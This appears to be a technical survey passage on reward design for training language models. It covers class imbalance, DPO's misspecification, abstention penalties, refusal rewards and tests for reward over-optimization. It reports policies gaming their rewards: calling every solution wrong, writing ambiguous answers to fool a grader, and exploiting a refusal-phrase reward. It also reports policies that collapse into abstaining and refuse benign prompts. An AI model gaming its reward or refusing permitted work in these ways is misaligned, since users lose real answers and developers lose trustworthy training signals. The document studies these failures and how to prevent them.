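When Yang and colleagues trained only on critiques of the policy's own fresh solutions, the policy created an imbalance itself. It learned to write wrong solutions, which is easy, and then call every solution wrong. Its verdicts were correct and earned the full reward. Using a fixed set of solutions that the policy couldn't influence prevented this, and so did adding a reward for solving the problems. The original reward already checked each verdict without error, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped. A developer who balances the data once, before training, can miss this kind of imbalance.

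### Unequal numbers of comparisons in DPO

For DPO, balance also concerns which kinds of response the pairs compare. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which every comparison is sound, but DPO still reverses a preference because one kind of comparison is much more common than the others.

The example has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. To make it concrete, call them a polite refusal, a helpful answer and a curt refusal. The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ:

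probabilities of (polite, helpful, curt) ∝ (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

At θ = 0, all three responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes polite refusals more likely and helpful answers less likely. The policy can't make both more likely than curt refusals, even though both have higher true rewards.

Each kind of comparison pushes θ in one direction. At the start of training with β = 1, a comparison between the polite and the curt refusal pushes θ up with a strength of 0.23. Comparisons between the helpful answer and a refusal push θ down, with a strength of 0.46 for the polite refusal and 0.38 for the curt one. If each kind appears ten times, the total is 2.3 upwards and 8.4 downwards, so the policy learns to prefer helpful answers. With 50 comparisons between the two refusals and five of each other kind, the total is 11.6 upwards and 4.2 downwards.

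The table shows the trained policies. AuxDPO is the alternative that Gopalan and colleagues propose.

| Comparisons | Method | Polite refusal | Helpful answer | Curt refusal | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 10 of each kind | DPO | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10 of each kind | AuxDPO | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |
| 50 between refusals, 5 of each other kind | DPO | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
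| 50 between refusals, 5 of each other kind | AuxDPO | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

With the unequal counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. When there are five comparisons of each other kind, about 18 comparisons between the two refusals are enough to push θ in the wrong direction. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact preference rates.

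Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward comes closest to the true preferences, weighting each kind of comparison by how often it appears. These weights matter only if no policy can match all the preferences at once. DPO then fits the common comparisons at the expense of the rare ones.

The result therefore depends on the policy being too limited to express the true reward. A policy that could set all three probabilities freely would get the order right with either set of counts. Even with billions of parameters, language models can't set the probability of every response to every prompt separately, so the problem could arise in principle. How often it reverses a preference in practice is unknown.

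They also argue that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem, but they assume the reward model has learned the true rewards exactly. A reward model with the same limitation as this policy would depend on the counts in the same way.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. These numbers absorb the preferences that the policy can't express, so the common comparisons no longer distort it. A penalty keeps the numbers to combinations that wouldn't change the policy RLHF would choose. In one test with a real language model, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues didn't vary the number of comparisons of each kind in these experiments, so the gain doesn't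 show that unequal counts had limited DPO's accuracy. Equal counts work in this example, but other rewards or another limited policy might require a different ratio.

### Resampling and reweighting

Developers can balance classes by changing how often each one appears in training (resampling) or how much each example counts (reweighting). If 10% of the examples belong to the rare class, drawing half of every batch from that class has the same average effect as drawing at random and multiplying the loss by 5 for rare examples and by 0.56 for common ones.

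The two methods differ in how noisy the updates are. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted batch is worth is:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For a batch of 100 with these weights, the effective number is 36, because ten examples carry half of the total weight. If the rare examples in a batch happen to be unusual, they skew the update. Resampling avoids this, but cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one leaves 200 examples out of 1,000. Repeating each rare example nine times keeps all the data, but the policy may memorize the rare examples.

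With GRPO, developers have to apply the weight to the loss, after GRPO normalizes the rewards. Multiplying the reward by nine on rare prompts has no effect if each group contains responses to only one prompt, because the normalization cancels the factor.

Yang and colleagues compared both approaches on their critique task. Their weighted reward for a correct verdict was 0.35/q on correct solutions and 0.35/(1 − q) on wrong ones, which gives:

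average reward = 0.35 · (P₁ + P₂)

The share q cancels, so the policy no longer gains by favoring one verdict. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The judging tests used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

| Critique data | Solving problems | Judging solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| Random solutions, weighted reward | 58.0% | 77.4% |
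| One correct and one wrong solution per problem | 59.3% | 78.6% |

The weighted reward recovered more than half of the difference in judging. The filter did slightly better, but that improvement is small enough to be due to chance. On one of the five benchmarks, the filter's lead in solving problems was one question out of 40.

If the difference is real, one cause may be that they computed advantages over groups containing both solutions and critiques. At q = 0.1, a correct verdict on a correct solution earned 3.5, compared with 1 for solving a problem. In a group with one correct solution, two such verdicts, and seven solutions or critiques that earned nothing, the correct solution has an advantage of only 0.14. With the unweighted reward of 0.7 per correct verdict, it would be 2.0. The weights meant to balance the two verdicts therefore also reduced the incentive to solve problems. The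 filter avoids this because it doesn't change the rewards, but it does change which problems the policy critiques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used an extra reward to correct a similar imbalance. Its reward model writes out its judgements and is trained with GRPO, so it can fail in the same ways as any other policy. The model reads an answer based on search results and labels each sentence correct or incorrect. Human annotators labelled about 93,000 sentences for training and testing, 86.86% of them as correct. A model that labelled every sentence correct would therefore be right about 87% of the time but find no errors.

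Ma and colleagues first trained the model on the annotators' labels and reasoning, then continued with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for accurately judging whether each sentence was correct and whether it agreed with the search results. One version added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

The measure of success was the F1 score for incorrect sentences, which is high only if the model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Without the bonus and penalty, this score fell steadily during reinforcement learning, even as the model earned more reward. With the bonus and penalty, it rose from 0.338 to 0.345, and the score for correct sentences hardly changed.

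The extra reward therefore mostly stopped reinforcement learning from doing harm. An improvement of 0.007 is small for a training stage that took about 24 hours on 128 GPUs, and the model remained poor at finding errors. Ma and colleagues didn't test resampled data in this comparison, so it's unclear whether training the model on more incorrect sentences would have worked better.

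## Setting rewards for refusal and abstention

Refusing a request or answering "I don't know" takes no skill, and a policy can do one or the other on any prompt. Refusal and abstention are therefore the behaviours most likely to spread to every prompt, especially when most of the training prompts call for them. How far they spread also depends on the reward for each outcome.

In the abstention experiments below, a rule or a language model checks each answer against a known correct one, so reward model errors have little effect. Rewards for refusal, however, usually come from a learned reward model.

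### The abstention threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. A policy that is right with probability p earns on average, by answering:

p − λ · (1 − p)

The expected reward for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is above λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With λ = 1 the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, with λ = 3 more than 75%, and with λ = 9 more than 90%. Developers can therefore choose the accuracy they require and calculate the penalty from it.

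The threshold applies to each question separately. A policy with 40% accuracy overall may be right 95% of the time on some questions and 5% on others, and with λ = 1 it should answer only the first kind. If it can't distinguish the two kinds, answering everything earns −0.2 on average and always abstaining earns 0.

A learned reward model also implies an accuracy threshold for answering, even though nobody chose it. If the model scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers as c, a and w, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when accuracy is above (a − w) / (c − w). With scores of 2.0 for a correct answer and 1.5 for a fluent wrong one, the threshold is 60% if an abstention scores 1.8 and 80% if it scores 1.9. If an abstention scores below 1.5, answering always has the higher expected reward. Small errors in the reward model can therefore turn a cautious policy into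 one that always guesses, or the reverse.

### Why GRPO can overshoot the threshold

If a GRPO group has seven wrong answers scored −1 and one abstention scored 0, the mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The abstention's advantage is then about +2.65, and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. The advantages would be the same if wrong answers were scored −0.01, because normalization removes the size of the gap between the two rewards.

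This push towards abstention is correct if the policy always gets the question wrong, but seven answers can also all be wrong by chance. With λ = 1/9 the threshold is 10%, so a policy with 20% accuracy should answer. In groups with seven answers and one abstention, all seven answers are wrong 21% of the time, which gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65. Its advantage is only −0.11 when one answer is correct and −0.38 when two are. The average over all such groups is +0.31, so training makes abstention more likely even though answering has a higher expected reward.

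The effective threshold for these groups is about 26% instead of 10%. With λ = 9, the threshold falls from 90% to about 74%. Only λ = 1 leaves it unchanged, at 50%. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the distortion. In the example with 20% accuracy, the abstention's average advantage is then −0.10, which has the right sign.

### A critical penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the threshold with this mean-only version of GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, whose problems all have answers, so every abstention was a false claim of ignorance. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. Solving the threshold for the penalty gives the critical value:

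λ* = p / (1 − p) = 0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34

They counted a run as surviving if the final policy answered at least 60% of held-out problems and as collapsed if it answered at most 20%. The following limits on abstention are based on these definitions and on how they described the collapsed runs.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed | Abstention at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.34 | Below 70.1% | Under 80% in every run |
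| About 3 | 75% | At most 40% (one run) |
| About 9 | 90% | At least 97% (two runs) |

The policy trained with a penalty of about 3 kept answering even though the penalty was above the critical value. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, this happened because training on checked answers raised the policy's accuracy past the threshold where answering earns more reward than abstaining, before abstentions crowded out the attempts. Reaching that threshold required accuracy to rise by only five points at a penalty of 3, but by 20 points at a penalty of 9.

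Three runs are weak evidence for this account. The study provides stronger evidence from other tasks, mainly one in which the policy decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The policy could collect a certain reward for an unchecked claim, or try for a larger one by giving a justification that a program could check. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the nine policies survived when the larger reward depended on the check. All nine collapsed when the same reward was given at random, with the same average at the start.

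This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it only once the policy's accuracy is above the new threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tried the equivalent schedule on the logic task, but not on abstention. In one run the policy stayed at least 89% honest after the switch, whereas policies trained on the harsher terms from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

### Collapse into abstention

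In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the collapse with ordinary GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 factual questions from NaturalQuestions and used a larger Llama model to check the responses against known answers.

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. The most common kind of group that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earned the higher reward. In the run with the smallest batches, the policy soon abstained on every question. Every response then scored 0, which left no gradient to make the policy answer again.

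The penalty for wrong answers was part of the problem. Before training, Llama answered 38.7% of the questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly, for an average reward of −0.17. Always abstaining therefore raised the average reward, though answering only the questions it could get right would have raised it further.

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group:

| Group of eight responses | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
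|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is correct | – | +1 | −1 |

In a group of one correct answer, six wrong answers and one abstention, the fixed rewards give the abstention an advantage of +0.90, and KARL gives it −0.38. But in a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, KARL still gives the abstention +2.65. KARL therefore has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group without a correct answer has no effect. In the second, all questions use the rewards in the table.

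This lowers the threshold. If the other seven responses all attempt an answer, abstaining gets a higher reward than answering only when accuracy is below about 20%, ignoring normalization. If only three of them attempt one, the threshold is 32%. The more the policy abstains on a question, the more accurate it has to be for answering to get the higher reward, because fewer attempts are less likely to include a correct answer.

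The table gives Llama's results on held-out questions from the same dataset.

| Training | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL, second-stage rewards throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

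Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL strikes the best balance, but whether it does depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If that harm is between about 0.5 and 1.5 times the benefit of a correct answer, KARL beats both the plain reward and the fixed penalty. The policy that never abstains does better below that range, and the policy trained with the fixed penalty does better above it.

The policy must still abstain on some questions after the first stage. When the first stage used the plain reward on every question, the policy stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Easy training data had a similar effect. Training with KARL on questions that the starting model got right about 90% of the time produced a policy that abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

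A policy can exploit the grading even when the correct answers are known. When a language model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as correct if they mentioned the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. Gao and colleagues therefore first searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know", and sent only the responses without them to the language model.

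### Adjusting for difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 but adjust the advantage of abstaining to the difficulty of the question. With p̂ for the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group:

adjusted advantage = normalized advantage + s · (1 − 2p̂)

The strength s is 1 in the main experiments. An abstention gains 1 if every attempt fails and loses 1 if every attempt succeeds. Only abstentions get this adjustment.

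The first version of the method put 1 − 2p̂ in the reward, which weakened the signal for correct answers. In a group of one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, it lowered the correct answer's advantage from 2.33 to 1.90 by raising the group's mean and standard deviation. TIAR adjusts after normalization, so the correct answer's advantage stays at 2.33.

But TIAR doesn't move the threshold. Under the fixed rewards, an abstention already has a positive advantage when more than half of the attempts are wrong and a negative one when fewer than half are. TIAR's adjustment always has the same sign as that advantage, so it only increases the advantage's size. In the group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, it raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65, which would make an early collapse more likely.

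TIAR's measured benefit over fixed rewards is small. Pan, Zhao and colleagues trained on 656 questions with known answers and tested on 31 datasets from AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes both questions a model should answer and questions it shouldn't. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the fixed rewards on 17 of the 31 datasets, about as many as expected by chance, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%).

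All the results come from single runs, and the tests of different adjustment strengths (s) suggest that chance plays a large part. On FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, accuracy was 54% at s = 0, 37% at 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. A weak adjustment seems unlikely to do so much more harm than a strong one.

### Opposite rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions

KARL and TIAR teach a policy to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, teach it to abstain when the question has no answer, for example when a problem asks for x² + y without defining y. The training data label each question as answerable or unanswerable, and the rewards for abstaining have opposite signs:

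| Question | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0.3, or 1 if it also identifies what is missing | 0 |

A symbolic checker compares answers with the known solution. A small language model checks the policy's explanation of what is missing against a reference explanation, so this part of the reward is less reliable.

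About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, so a policy that always abstained would earn at most −0.4 on average. Without the penalty, it would earn up to 0.3, as much as a policy that answered every question and got 43% of the answerable ones right.

The penalty also matters when it is unclear whether a question is answerable. Suppose a policy would solve a question half the time if it is answerable, and would correctly explain what is missing if it isn't. With the penalty, abstaining earns a higher expected reward than answering only if the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable, compared with 33% without the penalty.

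Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B first on worked examples and then with GRPO.

| Reward for abstaining on an answerable question | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The penalty cut false abstentions by almost half, but it also lowered correct abstentions by about 14 points. The exact size of the penalty made little difference. Accuracy on answerable questions was higher than before training, but learning to abstain kept it about ten points below the 67.5% reached by a policy trained without unanswerable questions.

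These rewards don't discourage guessing on hard questions. If a question is answerable but beyond the policy's ability, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. A developer who wants abstention in both situations must also penalize wrong answers.

### Different rewards for harmful and benign prompts

Rewarding the right behaviour on one kind of input can make a model behave worse on another. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two models to judge whether programs contain bugs. On programs with bugs, they set the expected reward for attempting to prove the bug at three times the reward for calling the program correct. After training, the models recognized 45% and 52% of the correct programs, down from 80% and 74%. Rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests can likewise make it refuse benign ones.

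Refusal rewards usually come from a reward model, since no known answer shows how safe or useful a response is. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, used the open reward model ArmoRM to score each response for safety, utility and honesty. Their method, Beacon, combines the scores differently for each class:

harmful prompt: reward = safety

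benign prompt: reward = min( safety, mean of safety, utility and honesty )

The table applies the second formula to three responses to a benign prompt, with invented scores.

| Response | Safety | Utility | Honesty | Mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful answer | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reckless answer | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

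If the reward were safety alone, the refusal would get the highest reward. Using the mean lets the careful answer rank first instead, and taking the minimum stops the reckless answer from offsetting its low safety with high utility. Taking the minimum of the three separate scores would lower the refusal's reward further, to 0.20.

Beacon also trains only on the sampled responses whose advantages differ most within each group. On harmful prompts, it adds a fine-tuning loss on a safe reference response, because GRPO produces no gradient when all eight sampled responses are unsafe. On benign prompts only, it applies an extra KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the model from before safety training.

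The next table shows harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks, and refusals of XSTest's benign prompts, many of which look harmful. "Direct refusal" means fine-tuning on short refusals.

| Model | Method | Harmful responses | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 26.0% | 0.4% |
| | Direct refusal | 18.1% | 37.6% |
| | GRPO | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| | Beacon | 2.1% | 1.2% |
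| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Before training | 52.0% | 0.4% |
| | Direct refusal | 21.9% | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| | Beacon | 8.2% | 0.4% |

On the DeepSeek model, GRPO removed three-quarters of the harmful responses but left the model refusing a quarter of the benign prompts. Beacon removed more of the harmful responses and led to fewer refusals of benign prompts.

The category-specific reward explains only part of the drop in benign refusals. On Qwen3-8B, adding the safe reference responses raised benign refusals from 10.2% to 14.4%. Adding the extra KL penalty to that setup lowered them to 7.8%, adding the category-specific reward instead lowered them to 6.6%, and adding both lowered them to 1.2%. The combined safety error reported for the same runs is harder to trust. Chen, Zhang and colleagues define it as an average over the four benchmarks, but they report 2.36% for the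 run with 14.4% benign refusals. That refusal rate alone would make the average at least 3.6%.

### Benign prompts that share the cues of harmful ones

The choice of benign prompts matters as well as their reward. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that models learn to refuse the harmless wording that surrounds a harmful request. One of their training examples asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Removing the harmful intent leaves what they call a refusal trigger, in this case a request for a legal and secure way to get documents from a filing cabinet.

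They used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts in this way and checked that it would answer the rewritten versions. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before safety training and all of them after fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone. Adding ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset lowered the refusal rate only to 71.4%. When the rewritten prompts were paraphrased to be much less like the originals, the same model refused 45.4%.

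Their remedy is to pair the rewritten prompts with helpful answers and use the pairs as the benign training data. The experiments below used supervised fine-tuning, so there was no reward to exploit. The averages cover three sets of harmful prompts and five sets of benign prompts.

| Model | Benign training data | Harmful prompts not refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | Before training | 83.4% | 6.5% |
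| | Alpaca, about 22,000 examples | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| | Rewritten prompts, 248 examples | 4.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | Before training | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| | Alpaca, about 22,000 examples | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| | Rewritten prompts, 248 examples | 3.2% | 28.5% |

A few hundred well-matched examples prevented far more false refusals than thousands of ordinary ones, but safety was three or four points lower. On average, models trained with Xue and colleagues' method still refused benign requests four to seven times as often as the untrained model, although the paper says the method brings these refusals below the untrained model's level.

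The Alpaca baseline looks unusually weak. The Llama model trained with it refused 96% of GSM8K problems, which have little in common with harmful requests, so something besides the choice of benign prompts may have gone wrong. The test also identifies refusals by certain phrases, so a harmless or useless reply to a harmful prompt counts as a successful attack if it contains none of them.

In preference-based fine-tuning, the same rewritten prompts could be used to build pairs in which the helpful answer is chosen and a refusal is rejected. These pairs would resemble the counterfactual pairs used to correct reward models.

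### Where the labels come from

Beacon and Abstain-R1 require a class label for every training prompt. Developers can get reliable labels by creating prompts of one class from prompts of the other, for example by deleting a necessary fact from a solvable problem or rewriting a harmful request. But someone has to label prompts from real users, and the right label for a question about drug doses or lock mechanisms may depend on who is asking.

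If a harmful prompt is labelled benign, Beacon still gives an unsafe answer a low reward if the reward model recognizes it as unsafe, because the formula takes the minimum. But if a benign prompt is labelled harmful, utility no longer counts, and in the earlier example the polite refusal beats the careful answer by 0.95 to 0.85. The prompt also loses its extra KL penalty, and any refusal supplied as its safe reference response further encourages the model to refuse. Developers using this reward should therefore check the prompts labelled harmful first.

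Random labelling errors are less damaging when the classes are easy to tell apart. If 10% of harmless cooking questions are labelled harmful, answering is still correct according to 90% of the labels. Near the boundary between classes, a few errors can change which response is better. If a phrase occurs in 40 benign and 30 harmful prompts, answering is the better response to prompts containing it. Mislabelling six of the benign prompts changes the counts to 34 and 36, which makes refusing better.

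KARL needs no labels in advance, because it infers from each group whether the policy can answer the question. This estimate can also be wrong. For example, a question that the policy gets right 20% of the time yields no correct answer in 17% of groups of eight and 41% of groups of four. When Gao and colleagues reduced the group size from eight to four, abstention rose from 40.6% to 56.8% and the share of correct answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of eight. But the estimate changes with the policy, whereas a label fixed before training can become wrong as the policy learns to answer more questions.

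## Testing for degenerate behaviour and for lost performance

An intervention against reward exploitation has worked if the degenerate behaviour disappears and the policy does its intended task at least as well as before. Developers have to check both, because stopping training after a few steps also prevents exploitation, but the policy learns almost nothing.

### Gold reward against KL divergence

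Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised a test that many later studies have copied. Collecting human judgements of every policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model defines quality in this set-up, they could measure exploitation at any point in training.

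Gold reward turned out to follow a simple formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast gold reward rises at first, and b measures how fast optimization then reverses the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a / (2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO.

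For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 6 responses gives the same gold reward as choosing from 22,000, although the latter gives a much higher proxy reward. A developer therefore can't tell from one measurement of gold reward whether a policy is before or past the peak.

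Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They fitted the PPO formula in the same way, but it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, changing the KL penalty didn't change the curve of gold reward against divergence from the initial policy, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They warn that this could depend on their training settings. Still, the result suggests checking whether an intervention gives more gold reward at the same divergence. If it only slows the policy's progress along the same curve, developers could get the same result by stopping training sooner.

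The DPO paper left open how over-optimization would appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO, IPO and SLiC, another method that trains directly on pairs. The pattern was consistent across KL budgets and in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so models trained without a separate reward model still need this test.

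### Comparing whole runs at equal divergence

Suppose the curve in the table describes an unmodified baseline. A developer trains it to a divergence of 12, where its gold reward is 0.46. A new method, trained for the same number of steps, reaches a divergence of only 1 and a gold reward of 0.75. The new method may score higher only because it trained more slowly, since the baseline also had a gold reward of 0.75 when its divergence was 1.

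Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models on a deliberately bad reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase. A judge classed 48% to 53% of responses as reward hacking after training with GRPO and 67% to 68% after training with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward is unreliable. But GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, and training lasted two epochs with both methods, so longer training with GRPO might have closed the gap.

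Comparing policies after the same number of training steps can also be unfair when only the reward model differs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-reward test with open models and made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human judges. Policies trained against the largest reward model improved more slowly, so the researchers trained them for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000.

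They also show that preventing a late decline in gold reward can reduce performance. With a single reward model, a KL penalty of 0.2 prevented the decline, but the final policy was significantly worse than the best one trained with a weaker penalty. With five reward models, a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline with no notable loss of performance when the policy's reward was the lowest of the five scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

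A fair comparison requires training each method at several penalty strengths, saving checkpoints throughout, and plotting each checkpoint's gold reward against its divergence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a simple example using best-of-n, comparing three reward models on 1,000 prompts. It varies n from 1 to 405 for each model, so all three cover the same range of divergence, from 0 to 5. The standard Bradley-Terry model produced the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores of the three.

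Developers can get the whole best-of-n curve from one set of samples. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses 256 responses per prompt, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If n of the N responses are drawn at random, the probability that the response at rank i has the highest score is:

P(i) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The expected gold reward at a given n is the sum of each response's gold reward multiplied by P(i). Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The expected gold reward is 0.50 for n = 1, 0.58 for n = 2, 0.53 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n = 4.

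Comparing policies at equal KL divergence is fair only when their training methods are similar. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A policy can change in ways that increase its divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. That plot doesn't work when an intervention replaces the reward model, because the old and new proxy rewards have different scales. In that case, developers can compare the peak and final gold reward of each run.

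A small divergence is no guarantee of safety either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions got worse almost immediately:

| Training step (of 476) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

These divergences may be averages per token, which GRPO software commonly logs. If so, 0.0073 per token adds up to about 1.5 over a 200-token response. Developers comparing their results with published ones need to know whether each figure is per token or per response.

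*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) provides an absolute standard by using samples from the reference model alone to estimate the highest reward that any policy could reach at a given divergence from it. If a method falls far below this limit, more reward was possible at the same divergence. But a policy could reach the limit for a proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's flaws. The paper's analysis of proxy rewards doesn't cover systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, because it assumes that the proxy's errors average out.

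### Accuracy on each class

Gold reward averaged over all prompts can hide the fact that a policy has settled on one behaviour. On a test set of 900 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, a policy that refuses everything would be 90% accurate overall, with 100% accuracy on the harmful prompts and 0% on the benign ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 50%, the same as for a policy that refuses at random.

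Two other common measures combine the same four counts. Let TP be the number of harmful prompts refused, FN the harmful prompts answered, FP the benign prompts refused and TN the benign prompts answered. Then:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between what the policy did and what it should have done, and ranges from −1 to 1. For a policy that always refuses, the formula gives zero divided by zero, for which most software returns 0.

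The table compares this policy with one that is right on 85% of each class, on three test sets of 1,000 prompts.

| Policy | Harmful / benign prompts | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 900 / 100 | 90% | 50% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 500 / 500 | 50% | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 100 / 900 | 10% | 50% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Right on 85% of each class | 900 / 100 | 85% | 85% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
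| Right on 85% of each class | 500 / 500 | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Right on 85% of each class | 100 / 900 | 85% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

On the first test set, the policy that always refuses has a higher F1 than the useful one. F1 leaves out TN, so answering benign prompts correctly helps only by reducing FP, which is small when there are few benign prompts. F1 works better when the class it measures is the rare one, as with the incorrect sentences that Ma and colleagues' reward model had to detect. On every test set, MCC reveals the policy that always refuses, but the useful policy's MCC still changes with the class shares, and only its balanced accuracy stays the same.

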